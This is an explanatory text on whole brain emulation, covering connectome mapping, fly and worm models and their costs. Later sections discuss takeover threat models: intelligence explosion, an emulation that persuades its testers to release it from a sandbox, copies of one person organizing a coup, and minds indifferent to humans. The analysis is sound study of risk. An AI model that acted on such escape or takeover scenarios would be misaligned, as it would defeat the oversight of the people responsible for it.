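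A person's score on a memory test can also fail to match what they experience. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet when asked to guess, they can point to objects there much more accurately than chance. An experimenter who looked only at their pointing would conclude that they could see. The experimenter can learn otherwise from what they say, but a replacement that perfectly matched the original neurons would also preserve what a person says, so Chalmers's switch experiment would not show whether experience had survived either.

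The lobster experiments are a small example of the problem. The San Diego neuron was an analogue circuit, while the earlier French and American group used a program running on a digital processor. Each replaced a living cell, and the lobster's other neurons kept much the same rhythm with both. But according to integrated information theory, the analogue circuit could be part of a conscious whole, while the digital processor probably could not.

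## Computer models built from scanned brains

The engineers who connected electronic neurons to living ones could compare the two while both were running. This comparison is impossible when uploading from a sliced brain, so the copy depends entirely on the scan and on earlier recordings. Neuroscientists have mapped the whole brains of a few small animals and built working models from the maps. Comparing these models with living animals gives the best evidence so far of how much of a brain's behaviour follows from its wiring.

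### From a living brain to a program

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and building the model. Recording comes first, because mapping destroys the brain. Researchers usually film the neurons through a microscope using a fluorescent protein, as Randi and colleagues did with worms. The films often run at 1 to 30 frames a second, too slow to catch every pulse.

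To map a brain, technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software follows each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. The finished map of neurons and synapses is a connectome. Modellers then write equations for the neurons, connect them as the map shows, and adjust whatever they could not measure until the model's activity resembles recordings of real brain activity. They may also give the model a virtual body, so that its outputs move the body and the movement changes its inputs.

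Zanichelli and colleagues call a model a simulation if it matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the causes inside it. An emulation produces the same outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. If you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory or report that there was none. Chalmers's principle covers only emulations with fine enough detail.

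A model can count as an emulation even if it is a poor one. Zanichelli and colleagues rated existing models on ten qualities, such as the accuracy of the wiring and the range of cell types, and none scored well on all ten. Two of the five authors build such models, so they know the weaknesses well but stand to benefit if the field is funded.

Here is how far the measurements have got. The last column uses estimates by Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

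| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system | About 50% |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain scanned, tracing unfinished in 2025 | About 80% |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain | About 1% |
| Mouse | 70 million | About 0.2% of the brain | About 2% |
| Human | 86 billion | About 0.00007% of the brain | Close to 0% |

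No animal in the table has both a finished map and recordings from nearly all its neurons.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but little about the molecules in them. A map made from its images therefore leaves out much of what determines how strongly each synapse acts and how easily each neuron fires.

Two circuits with identical wiring maps can behave differently if their synapses differ in strength. Suppose two neurons, A and B, excite each other through ten synapses in each direction, and each neuron's activity at the next step is the other's current activity multiplied by the total strength of its ten incoming synapses. If each synapse has a strength of 0.05, the total is 0.5, and a burst of 100 in A becomes 50 in B, then 25 in A, and soon dies away. If each has a strength of 0.11, the total is 1.1, and the same burst grows to 110,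 then 121, and keeps growing until something stops it.

Recordings narrow the possible totals. If A's activity falls from 100 to 25 after a round trip through B, the two totals must multiply to 0.25. Both might be 0.5, or the total might be 1 from A to B and 0.25 from B to A. B's activity would reach 50 in the first case and 100 in the second, so recording B as well would determine both totals.

Modeling a large network may not require recording every neuron. Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied this in 2025 with pairs of artificial networks. They gave a "student" network the same wiring as a "teacher" but not the same neuron properties, and trained it to reproduce the teacher's activity. The wiring alone often did little to determine the student's activity. When they also used recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the student's activity could come to match the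 teacher's in the rest of the network.

This is encouraging for uploading, since nobody can record a whole mammalian brain. But the student began with an exact copy of the teacher's wiring, and a connectome contains errors. Zanichelli and colleagues add that observing a brain is often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that experimenters also need to switch chosen neurons on or off and see what changes.

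### The worm

A connectome, or map of neural connections, is not enough to upload a brain. John White and colleagues published the roundworm's in 1986, after 15 years of work, but the worm still has not been uploaded. Their map, assembled from parts of several worms, had about 5,000 chemical synapses and 600 direct electrical connections. Later maps of individual worms showed that as many as 40 to 50 percent of the synaptic connections can differ from one animal to another, although worms behave much alike.

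The OpenWorm project began in 2011 and built a virtual worm that can crawl. Its modellers had electrical measurements for only a few of the worm's ion channels and had to borrow values from other species. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the model nervous system drives the body but receives no feedback from it.

BAAIWorm, from 2024, closes that loop, and its simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical. The model includes 136 of the worm's neurons. The modellers checked five of these against electrical recordings from living cells and assigned properties to the others by grouping them by function. A program then adjusted the synapses until the correlations among the neurons resembled those in recordings. The resemblance was close, but it is weak evidence that the synapses are right, because the program adjusted them to produce it.

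Other researchers have ignored the wiring and built models from recordings of neural activity alone. Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict what a worm's neurons would do for up to about 20 seconds. They estimated that predicting about two minutes would take recordings from roughly 8,400 worms, based on how quickly the errors fell as they added data.

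None of these models includes the peptides that carry some of the worm's signals outside its wiring. Sceptics often ask how anyone could copy a larger brain when there is still no convincing digital worm. An ordinary computer can run a model this small, so computing power isn't the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues blame missing measurements, and point out that scientists could not control a worm's neurons with light until 2005. In 2023, a group led by Gal Haspel proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which would take thousands of hours of experiments. If a model still failed with those measurements, the sceptics would have a much stronger case.

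### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The fruit fly has given better results. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the connectome of an adult female's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. The proofreading took 33 person-years.

Philip Shiu and colleagues modeled about 127,400 of these neurons as leaky integrate-and-fire units, which are simple model neurons with one changing voltage each. They took the number of synapses between each pair of neurons from the map, and used earlier software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to determine whether it excites or inhibits its targets. They had no measurements of synaptic strength, so they gave every synapse the same value. They set this value by activating the neurons that taste sugar at 100 pulses a second and adjusting the value until a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fired at about 80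 percent of its maximum rate.

The researchers then activated and silenced other neurons in the model and compared the results with experiments on living flies. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 percent of the model's 164 predictions were correct. The model also predicted that a little-understood group of taste neurons inhibits feeding, and experiments supported this.

This is the best evidence in the field that wiring can predict function, because nobody could tune a single number to produce 149 separate results. Two earlier groups modelled the fly's brain by guessing how its neurons connected from their shapes and positions, and their models could predict little about particular cells.

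However, the tests mostly concerned feeding and antenna cleaning. These behaviours are probably easier to model, since their signals travel from a sense organ to a muscle and may depend less on loops like the one between A and B. The score also depends on how hard the predictions were. If silencing most neurons makes no difference to feeding, a model that always predicted no difference would also score well.

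The model leaves out direct electrical connections and most effects of neuromodulators. Its neurons are also silent until somebody activates one, whereas a living fly's brain is always active. The map came from one fly, but mapping destroyed her brain, so the experiments used other flies. The 91 percent therefore measures how well the model represents flies in general, not whether it contains anything that particular fly had learned.

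Lappalainen and colleagues found another way to fill in missing values. They built a model of about 45,000 neurons in the fly's visual system and adjusted the properties of each cell type until the network could detect movement in film clips. Many of the model's neurons then responded as the real ones do, including those that prefer movement in one direction. The responses matched less closely when the researchers altered the wiring or swapped excitation for inhibition. Knowing a circuit's task can therefore partly replace recordings of its activity. This helps with motion detection, but nobody can specify the task of a whole human cortex.

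### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is head of engineering, released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding. The company said it had uploaded a fly. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the emulated brain had more than 125,000 neurons. Futurism quoted co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as saying the emulated brain's circuit dynamics drove "multiple distinct behaviors".

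Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* reports that Shiu's model determined when the fly in the demonstration should groom, feed or follow a smell, but the virtual body already contained routines for doing these things. It adds that the flashing neurons in the video came from a different model, the visual system that Lappalainen and colleagues had trained. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports instead that Eon linked the brain to the body with deep reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and strengthens those that earn a reward. On either account, much of the skill in walking came from outside the connectome. In Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, said that the company could not trace the motor neurons "because the body was not scanned".

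About two weeks later, Bing Wen Brunton and her team at the University of Washington showed that getting a virtual fly to walk proves little about the brain model connected to it. They connected a model of the roundworm's nervous system to a virtual fly's body and trained the link between them with reinforcement learning, and the fly walked. Roundworms have no legs, so the instructions for using six of them came from the training rather than the worm's wiring.

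Shiu largely accepted the point. He told The Transmitter that the fly was "not a full blown copy" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. He holds shares in Eon, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the web summary of the report he co-wrote. Kenneth Hayworth, who advises Eon, said he had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

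The criticism does not affect Shiu's 2024 results, which came from comparing the model's neurons with real ones, without a virtual body. It does suggest a simple control for future claims, scrambling the connectome to see whether the virtual animal behaves just as well. The Carboncopies Foundation would also examine the model's internal workings, for instance whether the neurons that track a fly's heading work as they do in a living fly, and whether the model has the memories of an individual.

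A larval zebrafish may soon provide a stricter test. Researchers recorded about 70,000 of one fish's neurons for two hours while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other sights, and then scanned the same brain. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues expected the connectome to be ready in about a year. Modellers could then build a model from the wiring and some of the recordings, and check its predictions against the other recordings from the same fish. In a promising smaller study, Vishwanathan and colleagues modelled about 3,000 neurons from the brainstem of one fish, and correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons in 20 other fish would respond to the position of the eyes.

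### The mouse, and what happened to Blue Brain

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue covers a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The MICrONS consortium published it in 2025, and it contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded from about 75,000 neurons in the living animal, over 14 sessions in six days, so they can compare what many cells did with how they were connected. Software found the synapses, and by January 2025 people had fully checked only about 1,700 of the axons.

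Wang and colleagues used recordings of this kind, without wiring data, to train an artificial network that predicts how neurons in a mouse's visual cortex will respond to films it has not seen. After training on data from eight mice, the network could be adapted to new mice by retraining only its outer parts. It is a simulation by the report's definition. It may be very useful for studying vision, but it is not evidence that the mouse's brain produces these responses in the same way.

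In 2025 an international team ran a model of the whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* gives its size as nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. Nobody has mapped the synapses of a whole mouse cortex, so the team filled in the connections from databases of cell types and of links between regions. Anton Arkhipov, who co-wrote the 2025 report on the model, called it "a technical milestone". He was talking mainly about computing power, so his claim was more modest than the headline's.

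The Blue Brain Project had already shown the limits of filling in connections between neurons. It began in 2005 under Henry Markram, who later helped run the experiments on electric fields in rat brain slices. In 2009, Markram said a model of the human brain was possible within ten years. Related goals became part of the European Union's Human Brain Project, which started in 2013 with a budget of roughly €1 billion over a decade.

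Blue Brain's largest recent model represents 36 cubic millimetres of rat cortex, with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. Its neurons are far more detailed than Shiu's, with many compartments and realistic ion channels. But the modellers had no connectome, so they placed neurons of 60 shapes at the densities found in real tissue, let a program connect them wherever their branches came close together, and then removed connections until the number of synapses was realistic.

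The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac described the results as "realistic instantiations of possible connectomes", meaning that the model's wiring is the sort a rat might have but isn't copied from any actual rat. The model reproduced some laboratory results, including the effects of silencing certain neurons. But circuits with very different settings can produce the same rhythm, as in the lobster's stomach, so a realistic pattern of activity is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. Some of the checks also used responses to whisker movements, which the cortex mainly handles in an area next to the one modelled.

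Blue Brain left useful software and data. Shiu's fly model, by contrast, had crude neurons and measured wiring, but it could predict what particular cells would do. An upload would need more than typical wiring because it has to preserve one person's memories.

### What a mouse connectome would cost

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, that proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and that the work would take up to 17 years. *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay Schons wrote for Asimov Press after the 2025 report, puts the cost at about $100 million and the time at five years.

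He relies on three advances. Researchers can soak brain tissue in a polymer that swells it to twenty times its normal size, so that light microscopes can show details that once needed an electron microscope. The non-profit group E11 Bio has found a way to give neurons different combinations of proteins, which show up as different colours and make the cells easier to tell apart. Google's PATHFINDER software can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour.

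The estimates are easier to compare per neuron, taking the mouse to have 70 million:

| Estimate | Whole mouse brain | Per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Wellcome Trust, 2023 | $7.2 billion to $21.3 billion | About $100 to $300 |
| Schons's guide, at 2025 prices | More than $70 billion | More than $1,000 |
| Schons's essay, with the new methods | $100 million | About $1.40 |

By Schons's own figures, the price would therefore have to fall at least 700-fold. The cost per neuron has already dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm connectome to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, but that 165-fold fall took some 40 years.

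The new methods have also had only small trials. E11 Bio demonstrated its labels on about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, roughly 1/44,000 of the volume of a mouse brain. At PATHFINDER's speed, proofreading a mouse brain would take about 6.5 million hours. If a person had to supervise all those hours, wages alone could exceed $100 million, so Schons's estimate seems to depend on the coloured labels removing most of that work. Even if the estimate is ten times too low, the cost would still be well below Wellcome's figure.

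Even with a cheap map, researchers would still need to record the neurons' activity. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can follow single cells only to a depth of about 1.5 millimetres. Schons thinks that recording a whole mouse brain at the necessary quality may not happen until late this century, if ever. He and his co-authors propose that researchers first study worms, flies and fish, where they can measure both structure and activity, and learn to predict how a neuron behaves from its shape, synapses and proteins. They would then apply those rules to a mammal's connectome. The swollen tissue helps because it can keep labels for more than 20 proteins. The plan depends on how well rules learned from a fly's neurons fit a mouse's, which nobody knows yet.

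### Models the size of a human brain

The best map of the human brain's wiring covers about one cubic millimetre of cortex, which surgeons removed while treating a patient's epilepsy. The sample contains about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses, and its data fill 1.4 petabytes. The first release included only 104 fully proofread cells, and experts had spent more than 3.5 hours on each. At that rate, proofreading the brain's 86 billion neurons would take one person 150 million years of full-time work. Recordings of neurons' activity are even scarcer. During brain surgery, researchers have followed up to about 100 neurons at once from a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes.

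Computers have run networks with as many neurons as a human brain. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors. The model ran at 1/120 of normal speed, so five minutes of activity took ten hours. Its neurons had about 600 synapses each, and Asimov Press estimates that real human neurons have five to ten times as many.

The researchers estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of their own brains. An MRI scan shows large bundles of fibres but no synapses. If memories lie in the synapses, the model contained none of that researcher's memories, which is a reason not to call it an upload of him.

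A team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre has shown that the JUPITER supercomputer can handle a network with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, about as many as the human cortex has. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann quotes the physicist Thomas Nowotny as saying that even with simulations as large as a brain, "we can't make simulations of the brain".

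Zanichelli and colleagues similarly conclude that, across the field, the shortage of data is a more fundamental problem than memory and the speed of communication between chips, though both still limit the largest models. Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick led a review that reaches the same conclusion. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Zhang and colleagues propose judging a model by how much measurement went into it instead of by its number of neurons. They expect models of individual people to combine detailed maps of small samples, statistics about typical circuits, and brain scans of the person. Such a model might help a doctor plan surgery, but it would use averages for nearly all of the person's synapses.

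### When a human emulation might arrive

Experts disagree by decades about when anyone will emulate a human brain. Markram predicted it would happen within ten years, a period that ended in 2019. Kurzweil predicts 2035, nine years from now. Eon says it will try to emulate a mouse brain next and then a human one. Schons once found the idea absurd, but now thinks it plausible that people reading his essay will live to see a human brain running on a computer, probably within the next few decades. Zhang and colleagues don't consider a synapse-by-synapse map of a living person's brain realistic at present.

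Some of the disagreement is about what would count as a computer model of a human brain. A network with 86 billion neurons already exists, and a model that predicts much of one person's brain activity could come fairly soon. A Stanford initiative plans to spend five years collecting data to train a digital twin of the human brain, although The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts about whether it is feasible or useful. Neither the network nor such a model would show that a person's memories can survive the move to a computer.

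Researchers could use worms to test whether a brain scan captures what an animal has learned. Worms can learn to associate a smell with food or with harm. Researchers could train some worms to approach a smell and others to avoid it, scan them all, and ask a modeller who didn't know how each worm was trained to predict how it would have responded. If the models could not recover even this simple learning, a forecast of human uploading within a few decades would look very optimistic.

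## Arguments that a designed brain would outgrow and control its designers

A working emulation of a human brain would at first be no cleverer than the person it came from. But its owners could run it faster than a living brain, copy it, alter it and add new parts to it, and some people fear that this would produce minds nobody could control. The fear is older than any detailed plan for emulation. Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) quotes Alan Turing predicting in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control.

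### A year in half a minute

A designed brain's simplest advantage would be speed. Minsky noted that events in computer chips already happen millions of times faster than events in brain cells, and concluded that people could design minds that think a million times faster than we do. A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so such a mind would do a year's thinking in about half a minute.

However, a brain made of fast parts is not necessarily fast. The processors in Fudan University's simulation switched far more than a million times faster than neurons fire, yet the simulation ran much slower than a living brain because each processor had to work through millions of neurons in turn. In the 1960s, the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that computers would send pulses a million times faster than brains, but thought that a machine cleverer than people would still need to do a huge number of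 things at once (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Giving each neuron its own nanocomputer would meet that need.

Heat would then be the main difficulty. If each nanocomputer used as much energy per pulse as a living neuron, a brain running a million times faster would need 20 megawatts instead of 20 watts. That is enough power for a town, and in a space of 1.2 litres it would produce more than a hundred times as much heat per litre as the core of a typical nuclear reactor. Better parts would reduce the heat. Eighty-six billion of the most efficient memristor neurons, each firing a million times a second, would need less than a kilowatt, but that excludes the power for the synapses.

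The builders could spread the parts out to cool them, but then signals would arrive late. If a signal takes 10 milliseconds to travel between two distant regions of a living brain, it would have to arrive in 10 billionths of a second in the fast brain. Light travels only 3 metres in that time, so the machine could be larger than a head but could not fill a data centre.

The rest of the world would also seem extremely slow to such a mind. Here is how long it would have to wait for some ordinary events, measured in its own thinking time:

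| Event | Actual time | At 1,000 times human speed | At 1,000,000 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone says a short sentence | 3 seconds | 50 minutes | 35 days |
| Bacteria grow overnight in a dish | 12 hours | 1.4 years | 1,400 years |
| A factory makes a new batch of chips | 3 months | 250 years | 250,000 years |
| Doctors finish a trial of a drug | 2 years | 2,000 years | 2 million years |

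Suppose a research project takes ten years, nine spent thinking and one spent waiting for experiments. Thinking a million times faster would cut the nine years to about five minutes, but the project would still take a year. A fast mind would therefore gain most in mathematics, programming and planning, which need little from the outside world, and less in medicine or manufacturing.

### More copies and more parts

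A surgeon takes well over a decade to train, but once someone had emulated one, copying could produce a thousand equally experienced surgeons by the next day, given enough computers to run them. There are not enough at present. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, the largest AI data centres of 2026 could each run about a thousand brains at level 4, which covers only firing and synapses, but less than one at level 5, which includes electrical detail. A thousand copies of one person would also share that person's blind spots.

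Owners could also add parts that no human brain has. Minsky expected researchers to start extending each of the brain's hundreds of specialized regions as soon as they learned what it did. They might connect the new parts through millions of microscopic electrodes in the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain.

People might accept such additions without wanting to build a superior being. *Survival, AI, and cognitive enhancement*, a set of lecture slides, describes a scenario set in 2045 in which your friends have replaced parts of their brains with faster silicon and are starting to find you boring. You replace part of your own brain to keep up, then the rest because the living tissue now seems slow. Then someone offers you a better memory. Each purchase is sensible, but by the end you are an artificial intelligence that no unmodified person can match.

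### Machines that design better machines

Speed, copies and extra memory would each give a mind an advantage, and *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) argues that a machine could provide such advantages itself. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He said the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition.

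Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument more carefully and divides it into three claims:

1. People will eventually build a machine as intelligent as an average human.
2. Soon afterwards, there will be one more intelligent than any human.
3. That machine will soon lead to one as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse.

Each claim assumes that nothing intervenes, such as a war or a decision to stop.

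Chalmers argues that a product can be more intelligent than whatever made it, because evolution produced human intelligence without any intelligence or understanding. This is his reply to the objection that no mind can design a better one because designers can only build what they understand. He accepts that evolution may have needed an enormous amount of luck, or a history too complicated for anybody to repeat. But even a lucky success is enough to refute the claim that a better mind is impossible to make.

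Another reply is that designers can work in teams. No single engineer understands every part of a modern processor, yet thousands of engineers can design one by dividing up the work and testing the results. So the question is whether a research community could build a mind better than its best member's, which seems much easier than one person building a mind better than his own.

But this reply also weakens Good's next step. A machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest engineer would not be better at designing machines than the thousands of engineers who together built it. If it had to start a new round of improvement without their help, it might fail. Its owners could close the gap by copying it, because they could soon have a team of such machines.

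Even a machine that can design a better one might not start an intelligence explosion. Chalmers says the argument depends on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent machines. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than the last, the 49th will be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original machine. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, the total improvement never exceeds about 21 percent. Chalmers thinks the first pattern is plausible, because small differences in ability among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. Nobody has measured this relationship for minds beyond the human range, and it is unclear what "100 times as intelligent" would mean.

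He also describes an explosion in speed alone. Suppose computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so an unlimited number of doublings would take only four years in total. The laws of physics would stop this at some point, but before then the time needed to manufacture chips would make the explosion finite, though still extremely fast. If each new generation of chips takes an extra three months to make, a thousandfold increase in speed takes about six and a half years and a millionfold increase takes nine, provided that physics allows so many doublings.

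Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation would most likely be what prevents the intelligence explosion, since people or the machines themselves might decide against it. Good (1962) noticed that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, but thought people could solve this by letting it improve itself, for example by becoming larger. An emulated person might also be reluctant to design a replacement but willing to improve themselves. Prinz (2013), replying to Chalmers, thought the most serious problem was that human life might end long before any of this happened.

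### Why copying a brain is not enough

Chalmers argues that brain emulation is a poor starting point for an intelligence explosion. The step from human-level machines to better ones is easy only if people built the first machine by what he calls an extendible method, one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent results. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but he says it isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children.

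Emulation has the same limitation. A crude emulation of Einstein becomes more like Einstein as its makers correct its errors, but once they have corrected them all, further copying produces nothing better than Einstein. Machine learning is different because researchers who reach human level with one learning program can try a better program or longer training.

Emulations might still help someone find an extendible method. Chalmers suggests that they could do research on faster hardware or in large groups, that studying them could show how thinking works, and that people might learn to modify them. The first of these needs no understanding of the brain. A thousand copies of a good researcher, each running a thousand times faster, would do a million years of thinking in a year. But they would still have ordinary human ability, and most of their experiments would take as long as they do now.

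The makers of an exact copy of a brain could immediately run it faster and make more copies, but they would need a further discovery to make it more intelligent. Chalmers does not count greater speed or numbers as an increase in intelligence. But the distinction may not matter much for control. A rival company whose staff had a century to think between board meetings would be very hard to compete with, even if none of them was a genius.

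### Whose values the machine would have

How much the makers of an artificial brain could trust it depends greatly on what they took from a living one. A faithful copy has one person's whole functional organization. An edited copy starts from a person but has changes its makers hope will improve it. A neuromorphic system uses principles or circuits from brains, such as a rule by which synapses learn, without copying any particular person.

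| | Faithful copy | Edited copy | Neuromorphic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values at the start | One person's | One person's, unless the edits disturb them | Whatever its design and training produce |
| What makers can compare it with | The person | The person, except where they made changes | Only its own past behaviour |
| A typical way to go wrong | The person handles power badly | A change to memory also changes a motive | It pursues something no human wanted |

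Chalmers prefers emulating or enhancing human brains to other routes, because the resulting minds would probably share our basic values, and their faults would at least be familiar. He adds that even a faithful copy's less basic values could change with its circumstances. For example, someone who values his own survival may start to care more about the interests of emulations once he is one.

The makers might copy someone who had been honest all their life, but that person would never have had the copy's power or thought a million times faster than everyone else. If a supervisor checked on the copy once a day, it would experience about 2,700 years between checks. Human character changes noticeably in 30 years, so even a perfect copy might have little in common with the original by the second check.

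An edited copy is harder to predict, because people do not know how to change one part of a mind without affecting others. For example, Parkinson's drugs led some patients to gamble. Greatly increasing someone's intelligence would probably change their mind more than any drug does, and might have larger side effects.

The neuromorphic system isn't a copy of a particular person, so the argument that it will share human values doesn't apply. Copying a learning rule from someone's brain doesn't copy that person's values. People could still train the system to behave well, but they would face the same problem as with any other artificial intelligence.

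Chalmers considers testing a new mind in a simulated world with no connection to ours. For this to be secure, the mind must learn as little as possible about people, because a very intelligent one could otherwise work out how to persuade us to release it. He thinks complete security is impossible, since watching the simulation lets information out, but that the method could still be useful early on. The method would suit a neuromorphic system much better than an emulation, because a copied person would already know what people fear, whom to flatter and that there is an outside world.

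### The brain builder who feared his own work

Hugo de Garis ran a "brain builder" group at Utah State University and said publicly that he feared such work would succeed. *An artificial brain* (de Garis and Korkin, 2001) describes his machine, which bred neural circuits instead of designing them. It started with about a hundred circuits, each with a string of ones and zeros that determined how its simulated neurons would grow. The machine tested how closely each circuit's output matched a target, deleted the worst circuits, and copied the best with random changes. After several hundred rounds, it kept the best circuit. The process took about a second because the circuits grew in hardware.

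The plan was to evolve 64,000 of these circuits, or modules, and connect them into a brain of 75 million neurons that would control a robot kitten. De Garis and Korkin said the method could produce circuits too complex for human engineers to design. This modestly supports the evolutionary argument against the claim that designers can build only what they understand. The support is limited because a single module was tiny, and in their example its output followed the target curve fairly well for only a limited time.

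On their schedule, evolving all 64,000 modules at a second each would take about 18 hours. But they expected an engineer to need about half an hour per module to decide what it should do and how to score it, or 32,000 hours in total. The machine's builders didn't need to understand how a circuit worked, but they still had to decide what it should do.

*The Artilect War* (de Garis, 2001) predicted that artificial brains, which it called "artilects" (short for "artificial intellects"), would eventually become trillions of trillions of times more intelligent than ours. De Garis expected people to split into Cosmists, who would regard building artilects as humanity's destiny, and Terrans, who would think the risk of extermination too great. He said artilects might treat us well because we made them, but nobody could be certain. They might think of us as we think of mosquitoes, which people swat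 without hesitation even though they are marvels of engineering. De Garis kept building artificial brains despite the risk because the prospect of making something godlike filled him with religious awe.

De Garis's enormous numbers are not good evidence that machines would be vastly more intelligent than people. They come from storing one bit on each atom and from the power of quantum computers, so they measure storage and calculation, and he gives no reason to think that intelligence grows in proportion. Quantum computers also give a large advantage only on certain kinds of problem. His mosquito comparison does not depend on those numbers, because a much smaller difference in ability might be enough to make a mind indifferent to us, and it could harm people without hating them. Evolved machines are a further worry because, as Chalmers argues, anything that evolved by maximizing its own reproduction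 is unlikely to put another species first. De Garis's circuits avoided this problem because engineers chose the targets, but a population of artificial brains competing for computers might not.

### Copies that act together

The economist Robin Hanson has studied that kind of competition since the 1990s. In his scenario, large numbers of emulations work for many rival firms, and no single mind takes over. Because anyone can copy a good worker, wages fall. If an emulation earns $50 an hour and its hardware costs $10 an hour to run, owners will keep making copies until each earns little more than $10. Ordinary people could not live on such wages, but those who owned shares or property might become rich.

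Selective copying could change humanity's values without changing any individual's. Suppose one person in a thousand is happy to work with no holidays and no private life. If employers copy only such people, almost every emulation will soon have that attitude, even though each is a perfect copy. The makers could verify every brain they scanned and still produce a population very different from the original.

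Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that competition would favour groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He compared such groups to social insects in *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, a talk from the same year. A worker bee will die for a hive of its close relatives, and an emulation's relatives could be much closer, since they might have been copied from the same person that morning. If the group saved a copy of an emulation before she began a dangerous task and she died, it would lose only the memories she had formed since then.

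According to Altair and Sotala, most of the advantages come from how easily such groups could copy members and keep the ones with useful traits. A group could test one member's loyalty a thousand times, keep the copy that passed every test, and use that copy to fill all its posts. Such a group might avoid the leaks that often cause human conspiracies to fail.

Shulman thinks such groups could increase the risk of overriding human values but could also help solve problems that need global cooperation. Both effects come from their unity. For example, if two countries' negotiators were copies of one trusted person, each could predict fairly well whether the other would keep a promise. But a coup would be much easier to organize if an army's officers were all copies of one ambitious person.

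Copies might not stay united, since at a million times human speed each could gain years of separate experience within minutes. The group could keep them loyal by regularly restoring them from the saved original, but they would then lose whatever they had learned. Owners who let copies keep their experience would have to keep checking the copies' loyalty.

Hanson was not convinced that emulations would lead to rule by a single mind. In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, he treats Shulman's paper as another argument for the view that one powerful mind will soon govern the world, a view he had already debated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose organization promoted it. According to Chalmers, Hanson has also argued that it matters more for artificial minds to obey the law than to share our values, since this is how people with very different values already live together. Chalmers replies that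 minds much more powerful than us would have little reason to obey our laws, and that their own laws might protect us no better than ours protect ants. Hanson's argument is much more convincing for a world of many roughly equal emulations, who would need laws to protect them from one another, than for a world where one group gets far ahead.

### Whether emulation research makes things safer

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that emulation would be safer if scientists published their methods instead of keeping them secret, provided people could keep the computers running it secure. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, openness might make emulation more dangerous. An intruder who copied somebody's emulation would have the whole person, including her passwords and memories, and could run her wherever he liked. Published methods would make that easier. They tentatively favoured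 open research because they thought some arguments suggested that computers could be made secure enough.

Others worry about what the research would reveal long before it produced a person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns that others could use partial emulations, or learning methods that scientists had found in the brain, to build a dangerous artificial intelligence. A project meant to copy a brain faithfully might therefore produce a neuromorphic system first. But Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that the neuroscientist Randal Koene and Anders Sandberg thought the research might not help AI very much, since people can copy a brain without understanding how its circuits produce thought.

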